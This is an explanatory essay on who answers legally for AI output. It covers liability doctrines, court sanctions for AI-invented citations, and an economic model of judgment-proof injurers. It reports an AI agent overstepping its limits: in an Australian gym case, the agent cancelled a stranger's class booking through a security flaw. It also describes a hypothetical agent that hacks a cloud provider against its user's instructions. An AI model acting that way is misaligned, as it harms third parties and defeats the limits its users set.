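# Is a Responsible Human Enough? Accountability for AI Output and the Safeguards Around It

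## What it means to hold a person responsible for AI output

Accountability for AI output concerns who must answer for it when an AI system produces something wrong or does something harmful. Laws, courts, employers and professional bodies usually name a human, the *responsible person*, such as the lawyer who signed the filing or the doctor who approved the diagnosis. This arrangement is old and often works, but it has come under strain, partly because AI systems now do more than write text for people to read. An *AI agent* carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing files or spending money, and may take many of them before anyone checks them.

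In August 2026, ABC News reported a small example from Australia. A man who found booking gym classes a chore gave the job to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model use other software on its user's behalf. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent found that the gym's booking software had weak authorisation controls and that the agent could reserve places long before booking opened. The man was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether he could move higher. The agent tested whether it could cancel the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation worked, moving the man up to third. He told the agent to put the stranger back, but it replied that it couldn't.

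All of this is alleged, based on the man's own account and his chat log. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* noted public scepticism, since his employer sells AI products to businesses. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described the episode as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but no police force or regulator has publicly called it an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, responded the next day by advising individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a human review and approve the agents' actions (ASD, 2026). This advice puts most of the burden on the user.

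### The four jobs of accountability

Accountability has four purposes: to have someone explain the result, to make someone pay for the harm, to deter people from causing it, and to have someone correct the cause. If everyone agrees that the user must answer for the cancelled reservation, what that achieves depends on which purpose it is meant to serve.

Lawyers and institutional theorists tend to stress different purposes of holding someone responsible. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community, whose reasons for imposing liability included compensation, deterrence and holding the party at fault to account. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) also records a competing wish to protect innovation. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, an essay on institutions, emphasizes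 explanation, correction, and the power to intervene in a decision and contest it.

In the gym case, the user can explain what he asked for and hand over the log, but he cannot explain why the agent tested its idea on a real person's booking. The agent's written reasoning may not settle that either, because such text is not a reliable record of how a model reached its decision. Compensating the displaced member would be easy, since the loss is a place in a queue. But nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told the member what had happened, so the member may not know there is anything to claim.

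Deterrence gives some reason to punish the man. The agent had already surprised him by booking outside the gym's limits, and a careful user might have taken that as a warning before asking for more. Still, he never asked it to remove anyone, so punishing him would mostly lead other users to watch their agents more closely or stop using them.

Naming him helps least with correction. The flaw was in the booking software, which he does not control, and other people built the model and program that made the agent ready to exploit it. He had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw, and could do little else. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio divided the cause in the same way when he told Information Age that the user's goal set events off, the AI's autonomy sped them up, and the broken authorisation let them happen.

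### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it also provides a good deal of deterrence. *Negligence* is liability that arises only when someone failed to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. *Strict liability* applies to harm the defendant caused, whether or not they took care. Courts have mostly limited it to defective products and dangerous activities; the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), concerned a burst reservoir that flooded a neighbouring mine. *Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, including work they do with AI.

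The choice between negligence and strict liability decides who bears the loss when nobody was careless. IMDA's working group examined this choice using a hypothetical case, published three months before the ABC report and surprisingly similar to it. A user called Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The document with her details is offline for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the cloud provider's servers to get it. This exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the break-in as a high-impact action but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

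The group considered it possible that everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care: the organisation that built the underlying model (the *developer*), the company that supplied the agent, and Alice. In that case a negligence claim fails and the victims bear their own losses. English law has the same gap. Except for a narrow set of defective products, if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to a legal statement summarised in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

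The size of the gap depends on foreseeability. A defendant need only have been able to foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A firm whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts may therefore be liable even though nobody predicted theft, because it could foresee some kind of financial loss. Some members of the Singapore group argued that unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable, since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. That seems too broad, because it would make almost any loss foreseeable. The group thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone first defined the type of harm.

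Strict liability would close the gap, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

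### Why the AI system itself cannot answer

An AI system cannot be held responsible in any of these ways because it is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, jail it or strike it off, as the technology chief of Singapore's GovTech agency observed in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. Courts attribute what it does to a human or a firm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from this rule in its legal statement, announced in 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* (2026). The taskforce, chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, concluded that existing English law can generally deal with AI harms. According to an overview of US law on the legal-news site Mondaq, American courts are likely to treat AI agents in much the same way. California already bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

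The best-known application is a Canadian case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel, and it refused the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

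The claim in *Moffatt* succeeded in negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision did not make companies strictly liable for their chatbots. The four jobs were done to different degrees. There was hardly any explanation, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. Moffatt won compensation. An employee had already told him that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which is at least the start of a correction. As a deterrent, C$812 is trivial for an airline, though the publicity may have cost it more. The decision is good evidence that courts can attribute a chatbot's words to its *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts a system to use. But because Air Canada was a large company facing one small claim, the case doesn't show what happens when a single person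 faces a loss they cannot pay.

American agency law also attributes a program's output to its user, but for a different reason. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. An AI agent does not qualify, despite its name. The Duke law professor Deborah DeMott explained in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both parties must be persons able to hold rights and owe obligations, and that a computer program is therefore an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. This is stricter on users than it sounds, because they lack a defense that employers have. An employer can escape vicarious liability when an employee does harm outside the scope of the job, on what the law calls a "frolic." The user of a malfunctioning program cannot use that defense, even when the program fails in a way that neither its designer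 nor its user anticipated.

DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that ran within fixed limits. AI systems can find security flaws, which makes them less like typewriters. Later scholars disagree about how far agency law extends to AI. Kolt (2026) uses it to describe problems with AI agents: they have information their users lack, they exercise discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat it as a list of harms that engineers should design against, and object to applying rules for humans directly to software.

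Attributing an act to a person is also easier than attributing a state of mind. IBTimes UK points out that the three Australian computer offences that might fit the gym case all require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. The man says he asked only for a place in a class. A Singapore court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a glitch led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. That test suits software that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may make a choice that no programmer or user had in mind, in which case there may be no guilty knowledge to find.

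### The argument under examination

The argument that naming a responsible person is not enough has four steps. Here, *cover* means the money available to pay for harm, whether from assets, insurance or a bond.

1. A responsible person can pay only up to their cover and can check only up to their capacity.
2. AI lets one person exceed both limits.
3. Beyond those limits, naming the person leaves harm unpaid and unprevented.
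4. So something else must do the paying and the preventing.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that few would deny. A court cannot collect money that does not exist, and a reviewer has limited time. People can argue about where the limits lie, since insurance increases the money available and good tools let a reviewer check more.

Premise 2 is also factual, but it needs evidence about size. As evidence of reach, Desai and Riedl cite a New York Times report of April 2026 about a man who, with his brother, built a $1.8 billion company using AI to set up the shop, make the advertisements and handle customer service. The story shows how much activity one person can now generate. It does not show uncompensated harm, and if anything it suggests the opposite, because the owner honoured the wrong prices the software quoted and kept testing it. As evidence about checking, Stanford Law School's essay cites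 the American insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a claim-review system to deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Every denial had a responsible physician, but none of those physicians can have examined much in that time. Producing another automated decision takes almost no work, while properly reviewing a disputed one takes about as much as it always did.

Premise 3 is partly arithmetic, since some of the harm goes uncompensated if it exceeds the person's cover and nobody else is liable. Whether the harm also goes unprevented is disputed. That depends on how people behave when they face more liability than they could pay, which is a question for formal models, and on how much professional discipline, criminal law and reputation add to deterrence. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at unprecedented speed and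 scale. Calo's expectation about negligence law supports the opposite view, but he was talking about companies, which usually have more to lose than an individual.

The last step is the most contested, because it contains a value judgement as well as a prediction. The law leaves many losses with the people who suffer them, and the Singapore group treated who should bear the loss from truly unforeseeable AI harm as a policy choice. The UK taskforce sees no general need for a new liability regime. Desai and Riedl are similarly confident in existing legal and technical governance, but their confidence rests heavily on engineering, especially on application programming interfaces (APIs). Programs use APIs to send each other requests, and an API can reject requests that an agent has no authority to make. Such a control is a *structural safeguard*: it works whether or not the responsible person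 is careful. The gym's booking API lacked this control, so it did not stop the agent. Desai and Riedl therefore object more to new legal rules for AI agents than to step 4 itself.

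## The case that a responsible person is enough

People who think a responsible person is enough can accept that this person's money and attention are limited. They argue that the limits rarely matter because, when everyone knows in advance who will be held responsible, that person either takes care or declines to use a system they can't vouch for.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has defended something close to this for years. In a 2023 talk, quoted with approval by the blog onfocus (2023), he said that "there is always a human responsible for whatever the AI's behavior is". In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a legal rule that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". They argue that a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should be liable for the same errors in an AI summary.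 Otherwise employers would have an incentive to replace people with software to avoid liability. They were responding to a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that such liability may make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and they find that outcome acceptable.

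### Why one clear owner might be enough

Naming a responsible person leaves little room for excuses. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a Nebraska lawyer whose brief cited fictitious cases told the state's supreme court he had uploaded the wrong draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were unconvinced and referred him for discipline. They hardly needed to know what had happened to the computer, because lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their filings however they produce them.

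The rule also requires no new legislation. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disciplined two California immigration lawyers over a brief full of AI errors. The judges wrote that the court's rules "apply with equal force" however lawyers prepare their papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* (2026). The chief trial counsel of California's State Bar likewise told Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* that lawyers "remain responsible for their work product" whether or not they use AI.

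Because the rule mentions no particular technology, it can still apply when the technology changes. Judges applied it to ChatGPT in 2023 and, by April 2026, to CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers. Rules specific to AI may become outdated sooner. Some courts require lawyers to label whatever they produce with AI, but the legal journalist Joe Patrice told KIOS that this will soon be useless, since AI is entering nearly all legal software and every document would carry the label. A columnist for the security outlet SC Media argues that technical regulation in general has this problem, because the technology has changed by the time officials finish the standard, while executives adjust quickly when they stand to lose money or their jobs. Still, not every court has been satisfied with the general rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Florida now requires filers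 to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

The person closest to the work also tends to know things that nobody else does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) is a good illustration. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two motions and added the results without looking them up. This broke the firm's policy, and his colleagues had warned about the danger. But only Reeves knew where the citations had come from. The colleague who signed and filed both motions did not know, and a regulator would have had even less chance of knowing. (Three lawyers put their names to the motions and each assumed that someone else had checked, so adding signatures did not help.)

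None of these writers means only individuals, however. Schneier and Sanders write "person or organization", and their main examples are companies such as Google and Air Canada. Schneier's 2023 talk also made people responsible for "what their companies do". The technology newsletter TidBITS, which endorsed his position, titled its article *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*. The SC Media columnist wants more than a named person, asking for tamper-evident logs, reliable ways to halt an agent, and insurers who price risky behaviour. Axios pointed out that courts can divide liability among several companies. Schneier and Sanders call liability only "one of the most important ways" to demand accuracy. The strict view that one human's name is enough therefore has fewer defenders than the slogans suggest.

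### Sanctions that reach people without money

A court can punish someone who has no money by taking away their future income. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases and admitted it only when a judge questioned her. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she owed more than $647,000, mostly from a malpractice judgment over a roofing dispute, and had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March. She had made no payments on the $7,500 penalty for the fake cases, which she had agreed to pay off at $250 a month. Another fine would have achieved nothing, but the suspension stops her from practising.

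A suspension by one court can also lead to suspensions elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit fined Mike Sethi, one of the two California lawyers, $2,500 and barred him from practising before it for six months. The Board of Immigration Appeals then imposed a matching suspension covering the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security, where an immigration lawyer probably does most of their work (*Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, Mullane, 2026).

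Some made-up round numbers show why this matters for deterrence. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes an hour, which the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. If the penalty is $3,000, checking pays only when skipping it carries more than a 10% chance of punishment. A six-month suspension costs someone who earns $150,000 a year $75,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%. In general, a purely self-interested person checks when

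c < p × S

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that skipping the check leads to punishment, and S is what the punishment takes from them. With money penalties, S can't exceed the person's wealth. Losing a licence raises that ceiling.

Losing a job can do the same. In March 2026 a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience announced his resignation in court after filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations, according to the National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*. People who have neither a licence nor a job to lose can still be prosecuted, but that usually requires proof of a guilty mind, which would be hard to find in the Australian gym case.

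Holding a person responsible works only if someone notices the error. Heavier sanctions also give people more reason to hide what they did. In May 2026, a federal judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer who had deleted his ChatGPT account to hide his use of it (Varona, 2026, *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use*). Courts try to offset this by treating lawyers more leniently if they admit what they did.

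Most sanctions also require fault, and carelessness is not always enough. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how David Schwartz filed a motion citing three invented cases for his client Michael Cohen. Cohen had supplied the cases, and Schwartz assumed that another lawyer had found them. Rule 11, the federal rule against baseless filings, normally asks whether a lawyer acted reasonably. But in the federal circuit that includes New York, a judge who raises the problem without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing sanctions, because the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the filing. The judge found "extreme carelessness" at most and did not sanction Schwartz, although he was responsible for the filing in every ordinary sense. Butler Snow also escaped sanction in *Johnson v. Dunn*, because the judge thought the firm had taken reasonable precautions.

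Finally, taking someone's licence doesn't compensate the people they harmed, so Wilson's suspension does nothing for the couple who won $625,000 from her. An order to pay the other side's legal costs does compensate, and these orders can be large. Rodriguez cites one for $85,567.75, while fines on individual lawyers in the cases he collected ranged from $250 to $7,500. Some sanctions also penalize the wrong person. In one New York case, a lawyer kept filing false citations despite repeated warnings, and the court entered judgment against his client.

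### What the court filings show

Courts have held lawyers personally responsible for AI-invented citations since 2023, so these cases are the best available test of whether a responsible person is enough. The main record is a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Charlotin includes decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few where AI use was not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

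KIOS reported that his total was more than 1,200 in early April 2026. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 American cases, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company that downloaded the file and counted the entries. Robert (2026) reported the newest figure, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), written for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives yearly counts for the American cases as a whole.

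| Year | All US cases (Langham) | US cases involving lawyers (Vaquill) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 (to 27 July) | 361 (to 12 October) |

Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%. In the UK, they account for 64% of the first 100 entries in a separate tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, and lawyers account for 18% (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

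Penalties for lawyers are usually modest. Vaquill found a sum of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, and the median sum was $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. The largest sum, about $110,000, comes from an Oregon case and includes the other side's costs.

These numbers seem to count heavily against the view that a responsible person is enough. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco wrote in *Johnson v. Dunn* that if fines and embarrassment were effective, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. Hundreds more cases followed. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford also stresses that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

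But judges see only the failures. The number of recorded cases, N, depends on several things at once:

N = F × e × (1 − v) × d

Here F is the number of filings drafted with AI, e is the share of drafts that contain a false authority, v is the share of those drafts that the filer catches and corrects, and d is the share of the remaining bad filings that someone spots and a court writes about. Sanctions are supposed to raise v. Nobody has measured F, so nobody can work out v from N. Rodriguez cites a survey in which 54% of lawyers at American private firms were using AI at work in 2025, but that doesn't measure the number of filings or its growth. N rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, from 14 to 207. If F and d had each quadrupled, N would have risen sixteenfold without any change in how careful lawyers were.

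The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, but some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which means a lower e. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, so there was plenty of room for improvement. If e fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, that alone would explain the drop, even if lawyers checked no more than before.

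Some of the fall may also come from errors that are harder to spot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). In an analysis of 3,609 errors, summarised in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026), 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A quick search exposes an invented case, but spotting a misdescription requires reading the real case.

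Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants avoids part of the problem, because only the lawyers have a licence to lose. If the threat of discipline were having a big effect, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. In Langham's figures it barely changed, from 40% in 2025 (208 of 524) to 38% in the first seven months of 2026 (256 of 668). The comparison isn't decisive, because the two groups use different tools and may have adopted AI at different speeds, but it fits Charlotin's view that the technology drives the number of cases.

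Courts have also imposed sanctions less consistently than the headlines suggest. Langham describes an ongoing crackdown, but by her figures courts imposed financial sanctions in 19% of American cases in 2025 and only 9% in 2026. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably awaiting a decision on sanctions, and courts often let self-represented people off with a warning. Still, most people who were caught paid nothing, so the record is poor evidence of what a reliable threat to a lawyer's licence would do.

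After the hearing in *Johnson*, Butler Snow commissioned an outside review of the federal filings in Alabama on which the five lawyers named in the case had appeared since April 2023. The firm concluded that the two motions were an isolated event. Because the review was not limited to filings with known errors, it provides a little evidence about how often errors occurred. It suggests the rate was low for one team with good research databases and clear rules, but it is a poor guide to the rate for a sole practitioner drafting a motion over a weekend or someone without a lawyer.

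The filings suggest that naming a responsible person is not enough to prevent errors, even easily avoided ones. They don't show how many more errors there would have been if nobody had been responsible.

### When naming a person works

Court citations are a favourable case for personal responsibility because they are easy to check. Manasco noted that even a spot check would have exposed the fake citations in *Johnson*. The harm is also usually limited. Sethi's clients had already won their case, and Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits (The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* reports that some practitioners think the sanctions in *Johnson* were too severe for this reason.

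There are exceptions, especially when the error is the judge's own. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated an injunction and removed a Mississippi judge from the case, after a law clerk using AI had put a non-existent decision and fictitious witnesses into an earlier order (Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026)). Even there, a higher court could correct the error.

The inequality above, together with the need to repair harm as well as deter it, suggests when naming a person should work:

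1. Other people can tell whose output it is. A signature settles this for a court filing.
2. Checking is cheap, and the person has the time and skill to do it. Looking up a case takes minutes. It is much harder for a court to establish whether a lawyer put any thought of their own into a document, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* points out.
3. Errors come to light. Litigation helps, because it supplies an opponent who gains by finding them. In a Connecticut case listed by Charlotin, the judge was especially worried because the other side had no lawyer to spot the fake citations.
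4. The person has something to lose, and sanctions follow often enough to matter. Self-represented litigants have no licence at stake.
5. The person can change whatever caused the error. A lawyer can adopt a new checking routine, but the man in the gym case could not repair the booking software.
6. The harm is small enough for the person to pay for, or someone can reverse it in time. A court can strike out a bad brief before anyone relies on it.

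These conditions depend on the task more than on the profession, so a lawyer who meets all of them today could stop meeting some by delegating more. Patrice is wary of the AI agents now sold to do legal jobs from start to finish. He told KIOS that mistakes happen in the middle steps, and that even conscientious lawyers will miss them if they took no part in those steps.

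## When the harm is larger than the person can pay for

A person is *judgment-proof* if they can't pay the full damages that a court could award. This includes people with no money, but also a well-off professional who causes a loss several times the size of their savings. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects the care people take to avoid causing harm. He imagined someone with $30,000 who might become liable for $100,000. That person treats the liability as if it were $30,000, the most they can lose, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be more careful.

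### Shavell's model

In the model, an injurer is someone whose activity might harm other people. The injurer can take care at a cost of x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but with diminishing returns. An accident causes harm of L, and the injurer has assets of y.

Society wants the cost of care plus the expected harm to be as low as possible:

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, the injurer owes L after any accident but can hand over at most y. A self-interested injurer therefore minimises

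x + p(x) · min(L, y)

where min(L, y) is whichever of the two is smaller. If the injurer can pay in full, the two expressions are identical, and the injurer takes the right amount of care without anyone having to tell them what it is. If y is less than L, three things go wrong.

The injurer takes too little care. Society's best level of care is the point where one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)L = 1. The injurer stops where one more dollar of care reduces their own expected loss by one dollar, or −p′(x)y = 1. Because y is smaller than L, the last dollar the injurer spends must reduce the probability of harm by more than the last dollar spent at society's best level. Care has diminishing returns, so the injurer reaches their stopping point at a lower level of care. If the first dollar of care saves them less than a dollar, they take no care at all.

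Injurers who cannot pay for the full harm also do too much of the risky activity. If the activity earns b, it is worth doing only when b is greater than x + p(x)L, with care at its best level. The injurer goes ahead whenever b is greater than x + p(x)y, which is a lower threshold. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the most it can lose is its $100 million in assets.

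Finally, victims go unpaid. After an accident they collect y and bear the remaining L − y themselves.

Once the harm, L, is greater than what the injurer can pay, y, increasing L doesn't change the injurer's calculation, so an injurer who could cause ten times as much harm has no greater reason to be careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when damages would already bankrupt an AI company, it has no financial reason to avoid making the harm even larger.

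These derivations assume someone who cares only about average outcomes. Shavell finds that people who dislike risk also take no care under strict liability if their assets are low enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of this effect among real injurers. People who use AI may respond differently from businesses that pollute, but they are unlikely to ignore the limit on what they can pay altogether.

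### A trader with 2,000 clients

In a hypothetical case, a sole trader with $300,000 in assets runs an AI agent on 2,000 client accounts. An error repeated on every account would cost each client $5,000, or $10 million in all. The chance of this is 2% a year. Testing every change to the agent on dummy accounts first would cost the trader $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%.

The testing costs $50,000 and reduces the expected harm to society from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so the trader ought to do it. But because the trader can lose only $300,000, their own expected loss falls only from $6,000 to $3,000. Nobody who looks only at their own finances will spend $50,000 to save $3,000.

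Under strict liability, testing lowers the trader's chance of losing everything by one percentage point. That is worth 0.01 × y to the trader, which exceeds the $50,000 cost of testing only if they have more than $5 million. Under negligence, a trader who has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if the error happens. Testing therefore removes the whole 2% chance of having to pay, although it only halves the chance of the error. That is worth 0.02 × y to the trader, which exceeds $50,000 once they have more than $2.5 million.

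| Trader's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the trader pay $50,000 for testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | No |
| $3 million | $30,000 | $60,000 | Only under negligence |
| $6 million | $60,000 | $120,000 | Yes |

Negligence has this advantage only if the judge knows that the testing was possible, finds out whether the trader did it, and considers skipping it careless. If the trader sees only a 50% chance of that, the saving halves and the threshold goes back up to $5 million. For AI agents, the chance may be even lower, because there is little settled practice to compare a defendant with.

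The two rules also affect the clients differently. A trader with $3 million tests under negligence and then owes nothing, so the clients lose an average of $100,000 a year. Under strict liability the same trader doesn't test. The clients could collect $3 million after an error, but errors are twice as likely, so they lose an average of $140,000 a year and are worse off than under negligence. A trader with $6 million tests under both rules, and the clients do better under strict liability because only that rule requires the trader to compensate them. If the trader has $300,000, neither rule helps the clients much, since each could collect at most $150 of the $5,000 they lost.

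Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money. This makes little difference in the trader's case. The clients can't recover cash already spent on testing, which lowers the strict-liability threshold from $5 million to $4.95 million, still about twice the threshold under negligence. But the advantage of negligence is less general than Shavell's model suggests.

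Now suppose that the business earns $100,000 a year before any testing or accidents, and that this fairly measures its value to society. Even with testing, it leaves society $50,000 a year worse off, because the testing costs $50,000 and the remaining expected harm is $100,000. The trader skips the testing, expects to lose $6,000 a year to claims, and keeps the other $94,000. Negligence liability doesn't discourage such a business even when the owner is rich, because a careful owner pays for none of the harm that remains. Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

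Clients could protect themselves by paying a higher fee for testing, if they can judge the risk and verify that the testing happened. Testing costs $25 per client and saves each of them an average of $50 a year, so a client who understood the risk would pay for it. Relying on clients to do this is less convincing when they use a service because they lack expertise, and it doesn't protect strangers, such as the person who lost their place in the Australian gym class.

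The trader is also unlikely to buy full insurance voluntarily, since 97% of a fair premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the clients. The threat of losing a licence or a career gives the trader more to lose, but $5 million is more than 33 years' income for someone who earns $150,000 a year.

### What AI changes

The judgment-proof problem is much older than AI. Shavell's examples include nightclub fires, spoiled food and oil spills. AI makes the problem worse if it increases the harm people can cause faster than it increases their assets, and there are three reasons to expect that it will.

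Most obviously, an agent lets one person do more. The harm in the trader's case is the number of accounts multiplied by the loss on each. If the trader worked by hand and could manage 60 accounts, an error on all of them would cost $300,000, which the trader could just about pay. With an agent, the number of accounts no longer depends on the trader's working hours. The growth in activity is reasonably well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing use of agents that operate with reduced human oversight, and the two brothers with the $1.8 billion company show how much a very small team can do. The claim that harm grows in proportion to activity is an inference, and it could be wrong if agents make fewer errors than the people they replace.

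The same error can also happen many times, producing a *correlated loss*, which is a set of losses that occur together because they share one cause. Correlation matters more here than the total amount of harm. Suppose that each of the 2,000 accounts had its own independent 2% chance of a $5,000 error. The average harm would still be $200,000 a year, but it would come from about 40 separate errors, and the total would exceed $300,000 only about one year in a thousand. A trader whose fees covered the usual claims could nearly always pay them. The trader would then bear almost the full cost of the errors and would willingly spend $50,000 to halve it. The judgment-proof problem would almost disappear, even though the assets, the average harm and the precaution are the same as before.

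It is less certain how correlated AI errors are in practice. If one model follows the same instructions for every client, a mistake in those instructions is likely to affect many clients. But a model's output varies, so some of its mistakes will affect only one client. People repeat their errors too, for example by copying a faulty contract template. The reasons to expect larger correlated losses from AI come mostly from how the software works and much less from records of such losses.

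The third reason is that starting a business like this costs little. A business with thousands of clients used to need staff and premises, and the money invested in them gave claimants something to collect. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that AI legal services already present "a classic judgment-proof problem". Many of the providers are young companies with little money that can serve thousands of users cheaply, and a systematic error could cost those users far more than the company owns. The argument is based on how the companies operate, not on a count of people who went unpaid, but its description of the business is plausible. The law does little to keep out people without money. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically let people form a company without minimum capital, so a trader operating through a company may put even less than $300,000 at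 risk.

Some injurers will also never have to pay, which further weakens their incentive to prevent harm. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, AI legal services often limit their liability in their terms of service, and suing them takes the legal knowledge and money that their users lacked in the first place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices and that several parties share responsibility. If these obstacles halve the chance that the trader has to pay, the strict-liability threshold doubles to $10 million, so even a trader who could pay for all the harm would have barely enough reason to test.

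AI could also make the error rarer. If it brought the cost of testing below $3,000 a year, the trader with $300,000 would test under either rule, and better models might make the error less often to begin with. Neither change would give the clients more to collect after an error, so the claim that AI widens the gap between exposure and cover is better supported than the claim that it increases total harm.

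### Benavides v. Tesla

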